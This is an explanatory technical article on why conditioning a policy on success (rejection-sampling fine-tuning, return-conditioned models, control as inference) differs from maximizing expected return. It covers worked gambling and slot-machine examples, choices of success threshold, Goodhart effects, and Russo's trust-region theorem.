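# Why conditioning on success differs from maximizing expected return

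## Background: two ways to get decisions from a model

A model that predicts how people, programs or robots behave can also help someone choose what to do. One way is to estimate the average result of each available action and take the action with the best average. Another, called success conditioning, is to look only at the cases that ended well and take the actions that were common in them. To "condition" on an event is to work out probabilities as if one already knew that the event had happened. The two methods often agree, but they can disagree, sometimes badly, when results depend partly on chance.

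Everyone who has won a lottery jackpot bought a ticket, so a person who copies the winners will buy tickets too and, on average, lose money. Van Tilburg and Mahadevan (2019) tested this kind of imitation in *When Imitating Successful Others Fails*. Participants chose six times between a sure $1.10 and an even chance of $2 or nothing. The gamble is worth $1.00 on average, ten cents less than the sure payment. Before choosing, each of the 96 participants saw the record of one supposed earlier player. The top earner had gambled five times and made $11.10, while the bottom earner had also gambled five times and made $1.10, so only luck separated them. People who saw the top earner's record gambled 2.56 times on average, against 1.33 times for people who saw the bottom earner's, and so had lower expected earnings. The effect was modest and the sample small. In a second experiment, people chose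 whose record to see. Most picked an average earner, and about three times as many picked the top earner as the bottom one.

Someone with a model of this game can put two questions to it.

- Which action gives the highest expected return? The sure payment does, by $1.10 to $1.00.
- Which action did the player probably take, given success? That depends on what counts as success, and on what players were in the habit of doing. If success means making $2 in a round, the player certainly gambled, because nothing else pays $2.

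### States, actions and returns

The usual setting for both questions is the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choices made in sequence. At each step, the agent making the choices is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. It receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. These transition probabilities are called the dynamics, which are deterministic when each state and action can lead to only one next state, and stochastic when several are possible. The gamble above is stochastic. Russo (2026) points out in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that text generation is deterministic. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word or word fragment, and the new state is the old text with that word or fragment added.

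A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The prior policy, $\pi_0$, is the distribution over actions before anyone conditions on anything. Usually it is the behaviour that generated the data, which is why much of the literature calls it the behaviour policy. A trajectory $\tau$ is the record of one complete run. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, writes its probability as a product:

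$$p(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The factors cover where the run started, what the agent did at each step, and how the environment responded.

The return $R(\tau)$ is the total reward along one trajectory. Expected return is its average over the randomness of both policy and environment. (Many authors also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. Nothing in this section depends on it.) Two functions break expected return down by situation:

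$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r(s_{t'},a_{t'}) \,\Big|\, s_t = s\Big], \qquad Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r(s_{t'},a_{t'}) \,\Big|\, s_t = s,\ a_t = a\Big]$$

$V_\pi(s)$ is the reward an agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if it follows $\pi$. $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ first and then follows $\pi$. Averaging $Q_\pi$ over the actions that $\pi$ would take gives $V_\pi$. An action's value depends on the policy that follows it, so the same action can have a low value under a poor policy and a high value under a good one. To maximize expected return over a whole sequence, an agent has to choose well now and at every later step.

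In reinforcement learning, the field that studies how to learn policies from reward, "prediction" has a technical meaning that can mislead here. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses "prediction" to mean estimating $V$ or $Q$ for a fixed policy, and "control" to mean finding the best policy. The models discussed here mostly predict in the ordinary sense, forecasting what comes next in a record, including actions. Success conditioning uses such a forecast for control.

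### Bayes' rule, entropy and KL divergence

Bayes' rule tells a reasoner how to revise the probability of $A$ on learning $B$:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The probability before the revision is the prior and the one after it is the posterior. Write $O$ for the success event, the yes-or-no event that someone conditions on. Putting an action in place of $A$ and $O$ in place of $B$ gives the success-conditioned policy:

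$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(O \mid s,a)}{P(O \mid s)}$$

The success-conditioned policy takes each action with the probability that action has in the given state among successful trajectories. This equals $\pi_0(a \mid s)$ multiplied by the fraction $P(\text{success} \mid s,a)/P(\text{success} \mid s)$, where both probabilities assume that the agent follows $\pi_0$ from then on. If the only reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the fraction equals $Q_{\pi_0}(s,a)/V_{\pi_0}(s)$, the form that Brun and Sun (2026) use in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*. An action therefore becomes more likely when its success rate is above the average for that state, and less likely when it is below. An action that $\pi_0$ never takes stays at zero probability, however good it is.

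The gambling experiment supplies numbers. Participants who saw nobody's record gambled in 31.5% of rounds, which can serve as $\pi_0$. Suppose now that success means making at least a dollar. The gamble succeeds half the time and the sure payment always, so the posterior probability of the gamble is

$$\frac{0.315 \times 0.5}{0.315 \times 0.5 + 0.685 \times 1} \approx 0.19$$

Conditioning improves the policy, but a player who follows it still gambles in about one round in five because the prior includes the old habit of gambling. A player who maximizes expected return never gambles, since gambling is never the better choice. Under the stricter standard of making $2, conditioning gives a gambling probability of 1.

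Two measures of distributions recur in the mathematics. Entropy measures how random a distribution is:

$$\mathcal{H}(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the participants' habits have an entropy of about 0.62, against a maximum of 0.69 for two options. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution $q$ lies from another, $p$:

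$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The divergence is zero only when $q$ and $p$ match, and the order of the arguments matters. If $q$ is "always gamble" and $p$ is the participants' habits, the divergence is about 1.16. Swapping them makes it infinite, because a policy that always gambles gives no probability to the sure payment that participants often took.

### Who conditions on success

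Developers of language models routinely use rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), a comparison of training methods, describes this as sampling answers from a model, keeping those that a checking program marks correct, and training on them.

In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for agents in the physical world, the developers sampled four candidate solutions per question and discarded those with wrong answers and any that failed two further filters. About a million worked examples remained for training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to training on human preferences, which it treats as a large-scale form of conditioning on preferred outcomes. The fit is looser there because a learned preference replaces the yes-or-no check.

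A return-conditioned policy conditions on a numerical return instead of a yes-or-no event. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) trained a sequence model on records of states, actions and the reward still to come at each step. At run time the user enters a target return, the model outputs the actions that went with such returns in the data, and the program subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives. In a toy example, a model trained only on random walks on a graph produced shortest paths. The example makes the method look more dependable than it is when outcomes are random, because moves on the graph involved no chance.

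In robotics, *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence, 2025) estimated whether each recorded action had done better than the policy's average from that point, and labelled it good or bad. The team trained the policy on both kinds of action, with the label as an extra input, and then ran the robot with the label set to "good". On some of the hardest tasks this more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved failures, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours. *ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applied a refined version of this method to data in which half the demonstrations were full of mistakes and retries. The robot stacked bowls successfully in 90% of 30 trials, against 56.7% for the strongest earlier method of the same type. Both teams label short stretches of behaviour rather than whole attempts, so a lucky ending doesn't necessarily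 make every earlier action look good.

In control as inference, the most mathematical of these methods, a researcher writes down a model of the environment, adds variables that are more likely to indicate success when reward is higher, and computes the policy as a Bayesian posterior. The prior over actions need not come from data; in Levine's tutorial, it is uniform.

This last approach is the oldest. Levine traces it to Rudolf Kalman, who in 1960 described how an algorithm for estimating hidden quantities from noisy measurements could also solve a class of control problems. Attias proposed planning by probabilistic inference in 2003, and Todorov, Toussaint, Ziebart and Kappen developed related frameworks between 2006 and 2011. Return conditioning has a separate and shorter history. Russo names Schmidhuber's "Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning" of 2019 as an early example and credits the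 Decision Transformer with popularizing the idea. For most of this time, people treated imitating successes as a heuristic that seemed to work. Russo did not identify the optimization problem that a single round of it solves until 2026, and Brun and Sun then derived how fast repeated rounds approach the best achievable policy.

### What success is evidence about

Learning that a run succeeded changes more than the probabilities of the agent's actions. Levine's formula for the posterior over trajectories has the same factors as before, but $O$ now appears in every one:

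$$p(\tau \mid O) = p(s_1 \mid O)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(a_t \mid s_t, O)\,p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, O)$$

The middle factor holds beliefs about actions. Given that a player made $2, the player gambled.

The last factor contains beliefs about chance events. Given that a player gambled and made $2, the gamble paid off with probability 1, although the true odds were even. Russo describes successful trajectories as selected both for their actions and for "lucky draws" from the environment. A policy that imitates them repeats the actions but "cannot re-create the luck". The pop charts illustrate how much luck can affect such a selection. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) cites an analysis by Liu of 8,297 acts on the US Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. Acts with a top-20 hit reached only about 40th to 45th place on average with their next single, while acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th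 had the best prospects for theirs. According to the same article, copying the successful often works, since they may be better as well as luckier than everyone else. It goes wrong when luck outweighs the differences in merit.

The factor for the starting state covers hidden facts, which are settled before the agent acts and which the agent may be unable to see. Liu uses Bill Gates as an example in ESMT Berlin's *luck bluff*. An admirer can imitate everything Gates did at Microsoft, but can't copy his rich family or his mother's acquaintance with the president of IBM. Suppose one founder in ten has rich parents, and that these founders succeed 30% of the time and the rest 3%, whatever any of them do. Then just over half of successful founders have rich parents, but an admirer with ordinary parents who copies everything they do still has a 3% chance. Hidden facts can also make a useless action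 look valuable. If founders with rich parents leave university more often, leaving university will be common among successful founders even if it helps nobody. Rawat describes this as the central difficulty of observational data, in which people's choices often correlate with unobserved causes of the outcome.

Only the beliefs about actions describe something the agent can control. It can decide to gamble, but it cannot decide whether the gamble will pay off. Computing a policy from the full posterior amounts to assuming, as Levine puts it, that the agent has some influence over the dynamics as well as its own actions. This assumption is harmless when the dynamics are deterministic, because each action in a given state has only one possible next state, and conditioning on success cannot change it. This is one reason conditioning on success is safer for filtering a language model's answers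 than for choosing lottery winners to copy.

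## Decide what counts as success

In the gambling experiment, raising the threshold for success from one dollar to two turned a mostly cautious policy into one that always gambles, even though the bets on offer stayed the same. Defining success therefore means choosing an objective, perhaps unintentionally.

Suppose that the probability of calling a trajectory a success depends only on its return, through a function $\varphi$ with values between 0 and 1. An action's success rate is then the average of $\varphi$ over everything that can follow it:

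$$P(O \mid s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[\varphi(R) \mid s,a\big]$$

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each action by this rate. So conditioning favours actions with a high average of $\varphi(R)$, which may not have a high average of $R$. Economists would call $\varphi$ a utility function, which measures how much each outcome is worth to the person deciding. If $\varphi$ is a straight line, only the average return matters. If it curves upwards, large returns get disproportionate weight and the policy becomes risk-seeking, so it may prefer a gamble to a sure outcome of equal or higher expected return. If it curves downwards, the policy leans towards the sure outcome.

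Decision theorists reached the same equation by starting from expected utility. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, interpret the expected utility of a lottery as the probability that it beats another, independent lottery. If success means reaching an independent random target $T$, and $\varphi(x)$ is the probability that $T$ is at most $x$, then the probability of success is $\mathbb{E}[\varphi(R)]$. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, showed that Savage's axioms for rational choice imply picking the action most likely to meet an uncertain target. Maximizing a probability of success is therefore a reasonable way to decide, provided that the target reflects what the decision-maker wants.

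### One bet under four definitions

Action A always returns 1. Action B returns 10 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, so its expected return is 0.1. The prior policy picks each action half the time, so its expected return is 0.55. Because this prior is uniform, the probability of A after conditioning on success is A's success rate divided by the sum of the two actions' success rates.

| Probability of success | Rate for A | Rate for B | Probability of A after conditioning | Expected return |
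|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R/10$ | 0.1 | 0.01 | 91% | 0.92 |
| $\exp(R-10)$ | 0.00012 | 0.01004 | 1% | 0.11 |
| 1 if $R \ge 1$, else 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.99 |
| 1 if $R = 10$, else 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0% | 0.10 |

Two of the definitions improve on the prior policy and two make it much worse.

### Labels that preserve expected return

The first row uses what Russo calls a faithful reduction. It rescales the return to a number $Y$ between 0 and 1, then labels each trajectory a success with probability $Y$, drawing the label once and keeping it. An action's success rate is then $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid s,a]$, its expected return on the new scale. Russo's guarantee that one round of conditioning never lowers the success rate therefore also applies to expected return.

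A random threshold does the same job. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, write expected reward as an average over every possible cut-off:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y] = \int_0^1 P(Y > \theta)\,d\theta$$

The faithful label is thus equivalent to drawing a new threshold uniformly for each trajectory and checking whether the return exceeds it. In the bet, A's return always exceeds the lowest tenth of thresholds, and B's return exceeds all of them 1% of the time.

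The choice of zero point still matters. If someone rescaled the bet as though returns could range from −10 to 10, the success rates would be 0.55 and 0.505, and A's probability would rise only to 52%. The label would still rank the actions correctly, but conditioning on it would barely change the policy. Zero should be the lowest return that can actually occur. Overstating the highest return does less harm because it shrinks both success rates by the same factor. That doesn't change the posterior, but it makes successes rarer and so requires more data.

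### Exponential labels

Control as inference makes the probability of success proportional to $\exp(\beta R)$, where $\beta$ is the reward scale. Over many steps, this conveniently splits into one factor per reward. But when rewards are random, the method exponentiates each possible reward and then averages, so an action's weight is $\mathbb{E}[\exp(\beta R)]$. Because the exponential curves upwards, a rare large reward can dominate this average. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) gives a one-step example in which action A always yields a reward of 1, while B yields 10 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. With $\beta = 1$, A has weight $e \approx 2.7$ and B has weight $0.99 + 0.01e^{10} \approx 221$. Tolpin prefers to average first and then exponentiate, which would give A a probability of 71%. The two orders agree when an action's return involves no chance.

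The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure payment that someone would value equally. For the exponential label it is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\operatorname{Var}(R)$$

where the approximation holds for small $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, B counts as worth a sure 5.4, which is 54 times its average. If returns follow a normal distribution, the formula on the right is exact, and de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, derive the resulting bonus of half the variance at $\beta = 1$. For returns with very heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are not especially rare, the average exponential can be infinite and the label has no usable objective at all.

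Lowering $\beta$ helps, up to a point. *Particle Value Functions* (2017) notes that the objective returns to expected return as $\beta$ approaches zero, and that a more risk-seeking setting need not improve expected return. In the bet, A overtakes B once $\beta$ falls below about 0.39. At $\beta = 0.1$, however, A's probability is only 52%, because both success rates are now nearly equal. The user gets the right ranking by giving up most of the improvement. (Sign conventions differ between papers. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts a minus sign in the exponent, so that a positive $\beta$ there means risk aversion.)

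The function doesn't have to be exponential. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) sets the probability of success to a logistic function of reward, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 0 and 1. For positive rewards, the curve gets flatter as the reward increases, so a payment of 10 gives only a slightly higher probability of success than a payment of 5. In the bet, this function gives A 59%.

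### Thresholds

Under return thresholding, a trajectory is successful if its return reaches some level $\theta$. The implied objective is $P(R \ge \theta \mid s,a)$, the probability of reaching that level. A student who needs a pass mark, or a firm that must cover a debt, may want exactly this. For anyone else, this probability is a stand-in for expected return, and how well it serves depends on the choice of $\theta$.

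In the bet, a threshold of 1 gives the best result in the table. With any threshold above 1 and up to 10, A always fails, so the conditioned policy always picks B. At a threshold of 0, everything succeeds and the policy doesn't change. Russo requires the return to be strictly above the threshold, and under that rule the policy would also pick B every time at a threshold of exactly 1. When many returns in the data are tied, it is worth checking whether requiring a strictly higher return changes the result.

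Practitioners often keep a fixed top percentage of trajectories instead, so the threshold depends on the data. If they keep the top 10% of runs of the bet, breaking ties at random, 95% of the kept runs are A runs. That share falls to half if they keep the top 1%, and to zero if they keep the top 0.5%, because all of those runs are lucky B runs.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues raise a different objection, that an objective with a fixed cut-off doesn't reward improvement beyond it. They instead take the logarithm of the probability of passing each threshold and average it over all thresholds. The logarithm puts extra weight on thresholds that the policy rarely reaches, so this objective also differs from expected return. For the bet, it is highest when the policy picks B about 91% of the time.

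That would be a poor way to gamble, but it suits someone who can try repeatedly and keep only the best result. If you can choose B 11 times and only the best result counts, that result is worth more on average than a sure 1. Code optimization works this way, because a fast program stays fast once somebody has found it. On a code-optimization task scored by the best of 1,024 attempts, the method reached a 7.7-fold speed-up, while two standard methods that maximize average reward ended up copying the input program.

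### Exact targets

A return-conditioned policy chooses actions given a target return $g$. As Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues showed in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), a return-conditioned model trained on unlimited data learns the success-conditioned policy with $R = g$ as the success event. The implied objective is the probability of getting exactly $g$, so a return above the target also counts as a failure. In the bet, the policy always chooses B if the target is 10 and A if it is 1. A target of 5 gives zero divided by zero, because that return never occurs. A trained network will still output something for that target, but the data provide no evidence about whether the output is any good.

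Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a case much like the bet, in which a sure payment of slightly less than 1 competes with a small chance of exactly 1. A user who asks for 1 always gets the risky option, and a user who asks for the slightly lower amount gets the sure payment. They add a second case that no choice of target can fix. A good action pays 1 nine times in ten, a bad action pays 1 one time in ten, and the prior policy takes the good action only 10% of the time. Conditioning on a return of 1 then gives each action a probability of one half, whereas the best policy always takes the good action. This is a fair criticism of the method, but the shortfall comes from how rarely the prior takes the good action, not from the target. When returns can only be 0 or 1, asking for 1 is the same as using the faithful label, and conditioning raises the expected return from 0.18 to 0.5.

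Conditioning on an exact target also requires data in which that target occurs. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe an $H$-step environment with deterministic dynamics in which any target that favours the better first action occurs in at most one run in $10^{H/2}$. For 20 steps, that is at most one run in ten billion.

### When a proxy beats the faithful label

The threshold of 1 did better in the bet than the faithful label did, 0.99 against 0.92, and Russo has a formula that explains why. Write $Q(a)$ for an action's success rate under the faithful label and $\tilde Q(a)$ for its rate under some proxy, such as a threshold. Let $V$ and $\tilde V$ be the averages of these rates over the prior policy's actions. Conditioning on the proxy gives each action the probability $\pi_0(a)\tilde Q(a)/\tilde V$. If later actions still come from the prior policy, the gain in true expected return is

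$$\tilde G = \sum_a \pi_0(a)\frac{\tilde Q(a)}{\tilde V}\,Q(a) - V = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Q,\tilde Q)}{\tilde V}$$

With the faithful label, $\tilde Q$ equals $Q$ and the gain is $G = \operatorname{Var}(Q)/V$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\tilde G}{G} = \frac{\operatorname{sd}(\tilde Q)/\tilde V}{\operatorname{sd}(Q)/V} \times \operatorname{Corr}(Q,\tilde Q)$$

The fraction compares the sharpness of the two labels, meaning how much their success rates vary between actions relative to the average. The correlation, which Russo calls alignment, measures whether the actions that do well on the proxy also do well on the true reward. A proxy is the better label when it gains more in sharpness than it loses in alignment.

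With only two actions, the correlation must be 1 or −1 unless a label fails to distinguish them. The threshold of 1 has perfect alignment and discriminates 1.2 times as sharply as the faithful label, so it gains 1.2 times as much. The target of 10 discriminates even more sharply, but its alignment is −1, so it lowers expected return by more than the threshold raises it.

Russo's larger example has 100 slot-machine arms with rewards between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine of them average 0.5 and mostly pay close to 0 or close to 1. The remaining arm averages 0.9 and nearly always pays close to that. The prior policy picks uniformly. Under the faithful label, the good arm's probability rises only from 1% to 1.8%, because its average reward is less than twice that of the others. A threshold of 0.8 separates the arms better, because the good arm passes it about 92% of the time and a typical other arm about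 30%. The good arm's probability then rises to about 3%, and the gain in expected reward is roughly two and a half times as large.

The order reverses at a threshold of 0.99, because the good arm hardly ever yields a reward that high, while the erratic arms do about 6% of the time. Conditioning now moves probability away from the good arm, and expected reward falls below its starting value. Russo finds that moderately high thresholds help substantially, but that thresholds beyond some point do harm. The example is stylized and doesn't show where that point lies in any real problem.

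Errors in measuring the return make high thresholds even riskier. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model a score as true value plus an independent error and condition on the score exceeding an ever higher threshold. If the error has heavy tails and the true value has sufficiently lighter ones, the expected true value falls back to what it was without selection, because an extreme score is then almost always due to an extreme error. If the error's tails are light enough and true value has no upper limit, expected true value instead grows without bound. They found that the two learned reward models they examined looked light-tailed, but they doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that with power-law errors, a common heavy-tailed kind, the score can even become negatively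 correlated with the goal.

### How a bad choice shows in data

For a single decision, the most direct check is to compute each action's average return and success rate from existing records and see whether the two rise together across actions. A weak or negative correlation means that the label rewards something other than return. Repeating the calculation at several thresholds also helps, since a label can track return well at one threshold and poorly at a slightly higher one. Longer tasks require estimating these averages for each state, and rare successes make the estimates noisy.

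A drift towards erratic actions is another sign. De Vries and colleagues tested for it with a decoy. One arm had the best average reward, 10, while the decoy averaged 0 but had noise that they could increase. As the noise grew, a version of their algorithm with exponential weights moved to the decoy soonest. Keeping the top few runs of each batch worked for longer, but eventually that method could not distinguish the arms either. According to their analysis, exponential weights give noisy actions a bonus that grows without limit as the noise increases. Under a top-few rule, noise only pulls an action's apparent value towards the cut-off, which makes poor actions look better and good ones look worse by a bounded amount. A method that maximizes average reward stayed with the best arm, but only when the experimenters reduced its learning rate as the noise increased.

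A quota can also go wrong by letting in failed runs. De Vries and colleagues trained a language model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which a run either succeeds or fails. They kept the best three of every five runs for training. The model's success rate climbed to about 40% and then collapsed. Whenever a batch contained fewer than three successes, failures filled the remaining places and the model learned to imitate them, which made successes rarer in the next batch. Keeping only the best one or two runs avoided the collapse.

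A user can also compare the return requested with the return obtained. Someone who asks for 10 in the bet and receives 0.1 on average has been selecting for luck. The gap alone doesn't prove that the policy chose badly, because it would appear even if B were the only action available. But the old policy averaged 0.55, so a better choice was available.

The distance the policy moved is a less reliable guide. Russo suggests it as an easily computed diagnostic because a larger move means a larger gain when the label is faithful, but with a proxy label the distance measures only the gain in the proxy. Of the four definitions in the table, the target of 10 moves the policy furthest and leaves it with the lowest expected return.

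## Condition once and measure the gain

When the success label tracks expected return, one round of conditioning cannot make a decision worse on average. An exact formula gives the gain, which can be tiny.

### One decision

For a single decision, write $Q(a)$ for the success rate of action $a$ and $V$ for the average of these rates over the prior policy's actions. After conditioning, the success rate is

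$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\frac{Q(a)}{V}\,Q(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[Q^2]}{V} = \frac{V^2+\operatorname{Var}(Q)}{V} = V + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}{V}$$

The third expression follows because the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. A variance is never negative, so the success rate cannot fall. It stays the same only if all the actions the prior policy takes succeed equally often.

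This argument still holds when success depends on luck, because an action that succeeds by chance 30% of the time correctly gets credit for a 30% success rate.

But the result concerns the success rate, not the return. In the gambling experiment, participants who saw nobody's record could expect about $1.07 per round. If success means making at least a dollar, conditioning raises the success rate from 84% to 91% and average earnings to $1.08. If success means making $2, conditioning raises the success rate from 16% to 50% but lowers average earnings to $1.00. Expected return also rises only if actions with higher success rates tend to have higher expected returns, which the faithful label ensures.

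The idea is several decades old. *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1997) gives conditions under which a procedure Hinton proposed in 1989 is sure to increase the mean return, even when it changes the policy's parameters a lot.

### Many states

In a longer task, each state has its own success rates, $Q(s,a)$ and $V(s)$. The difference $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is the action's advantage, meaning how much better it does than the prior policy's average from that state. Bayes' rule then becomes

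$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\left(1 + \frac{A(s,a)}{V(s)}\right)$$

An action whose success rate is 20% above the state's average becomes 20% more likely.

These success rates assume that the prior policy makes all later choices, but the new policy will replace it at every step. Russo shows that the improvement survives. Suppose the agent takes one action from $\pi_+$ and then returns to $\pi_0$. By the result for one decision, its success rate is at least as high as before, whatever state it starts from. Now let it take two actions from $\pi_+$. After the first, it is in some state where one more action from $\pi_+$ is at least as good as going back to $\pi_0$, so the success rate still cannot fall. Repeating the step until the agent always follows $\pi_+$ gives

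$$V_{\pi_+}(s) \ge V(s) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q(s,\cdot))}{V(s)}$$

The sign is "at least" because improvements at later steps add to the gain at this one.

Brun and Sun prove that expected return also never falls when non-negative rewards arrive throughout a run and the new policy multiplies each action's probability by $Q(s,a)/V(s)$. Here the new probabilities generally no longer equal the action frequencies in successful runs, but the reweighting works in the same way.

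### The problem that conditioning solves

Many policies improve on the prior, but Russo singles this one out because it solves a trust-region problem. A trust-region method searches for the policy with the largest estimated gain among those close to the current one. The search stays close because the estimate is based on the current policy's data and becomes less reliable for policies further from it.

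Russo estimates the gain as the average advantage of the new policy's actions in the states that the prior policy visits:

$$L(\pi) = \sum_s d_0(s)\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)A(s,a)$$

Here $d_0(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$ under the prior policy. The estimate leaves out the fact that a new policy will visit some states more often and others less. Distance in a given state is the chi-squared divergence,

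$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \frac{(\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_0(a \mid s))^2}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}$$

The limit on distance depends on what Russo calls action-influence, the variance of the success rates divided by the square of their mean:

$$\mathcal{I}(s) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q(s,\cdot))}{V(s)^2}$$

Action-influence measures how much the prior policy's random choice of action affects the chance of success. If the prior always takes the same action, or if all its actions succeed equally often, the influence is zero.

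The theorem is that $\pi_+$ maximizes $L(\pi)$ among all policies that satisfy

$$\sum_s d_0^+(s)\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \le \sum_s d_0^+(s)\,\mathcal{I}(s)$$

where $d_0^+(s)$ is the expected number of visits to $s$ in successful runs, including those that got there by luck.

The proof is short. For one state, write $x(a) = \pi(a)/\pi_0(a) - 1$ for the relative change in an action's probability, and $y(a) = A(a)/V$ for its relative advantage. With averages taken over the prior policy's actions, the estimated gain is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[xy]$, the chi-squared divergence is $\mathbb{E}[x^2]$ and the influence is $\mathbb{E}[y^2]$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, together with the limit on distance, gives

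$$\mathbb{E}[xy] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[x^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[y^2]} \le \mathbb{E}[y^2]$$

No permitted policy can exceed the bound on the right. Conditioning sets $x = y$, which reaches the bound. With multiple states, the same argument works if the averages are also taken over states, weighted by $d_0^+$.

In an ordinary trust-region method, a designer chooses the limit, but here it equals the distance that Bayes' rule happens to move the policy. The theorem establishes that no other policy within that distance has a higher estimated gain, but not that this is a good distance to move.

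The choice of divergence also affects which policy changes count as small. Russo considers a prior that takes two actions 49% of the time each and a third action 2% of the time. Switching entirely to one of the common actions gives a chi-squared divergence of about 1, while switching entirely to the rare one gives 49. Chi-squared divergence can therefore stay small when the new policy drops actions, but it grows large when the policy puts much probability on a rare one. Trust Region Policy Optimization, a widely used method, instead limits $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, which becomes infinite if the new policy drops any action that the old one took.

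The chi-squared divergence penalizes making a rare action more likely more strongly than $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ does. Suppose an action has probability 1 in 10,000 under $\pi_0$ and the limit on the divergence is 0.1. The new policy could then take the action at most about 2.3% of the time under the KL limit, and about 0.3% of the time under the chi-squared limit.

### Three equal quantities

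Because conditioning sets $x = y$, the averages $\mathbb{E}[xy]$, $\mathbb{E}[x^2]$ and $\mathbb{E}[y^2]$ all coincide. This gives Russo's identity, which holds in every state:

$$\frac{\sum_a \pi_+(a \mid s)A(s,a)}{V(s)} = \chi^2(\pi_+ \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathcal{I}(s)$$

The left quantity is the relative improvement from taking one action from the new policy and then following the old one. The middle quantity is how far the policy moved, and the right quantity is the action-influence.

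In the earlier example, where one action succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%, conditioning on success raised the probability of the better action from 0.1 to 0.5 and the overall success rate from 0.18 to 0.5.

- The relative improvement is $0.32/0.18 \approx 1.78$.
- The policy change is $0.4^2/0.1 + 0.4^2/0.9 \approx 1.78$.
- The action-influence is $0.0576/0.18^2 \approx 1.78$.

For a whole task, the exact gain in the success rate is the sum of $V(s)\,\mathcal{I}(s)$ over states, weighted by how often the new policy visits each one. The total gain can therefore be sizeable even if the influence of each choice is small.

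### Two nearly equal arms

Russo illustrates the method's main weakness with two slot-machine arms. Arm 1 succeeds with probability 0.495 and arm 2 with probability 0.505, and the prior policy pulls each half the time. Its success rate is 0.5. After conditioning, the probabilities of pulling the arms are 0.495 and 0.505, so the new success rate is

$$0.495^2 + 0.505^2 = 0.50005$$

The best policy always pulls arm 2 and succeeds with probability 0.505. One round of conditioning closes 1% of the gap.

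The policy moved in the right direction, but hardly at all. A maximizer chooses the better arm however small the difference. Conditioning on success weights each arm by its success rate, and rates of 0.505 and 0.495 barely shift even odds. With about 20,000 pulls of each arm, the difference in success rates is twice its standard error, so a maximizer could choose arm 2 with some confidence. Conditioning on success would still choose it only 50.5% of the time, even with unlimited data.

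Conditioning on success may improve a policy only slightly, even when some actions are much better than others, if the good actions are rare enough. Suppose the prior policy chooses an action with a 90% success rate once in a thousand decisions, and an action with a 10% success rate otherwise. Conditioning makes the better action almost nine times as likely, but the new policy still chooses it in less than 1% of decisions, so the overall success rate rises only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

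One remedy is to strengthen the conditioning. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, raise the success probability to a power $w$:

$$\pi_w(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\,P(O \mid s,a)^w$$

Ordinary conditioning is the case $w = 1$. Multiplying the prior by any non-negative, increasing function of advantage provably gives a policy at least as good as the prior, provided the advantages are exact. The guarantee therefore also holds for higher powers. In the two-armed example, the policy would need a power of about 110 to choose arm 2 nine times in ten.

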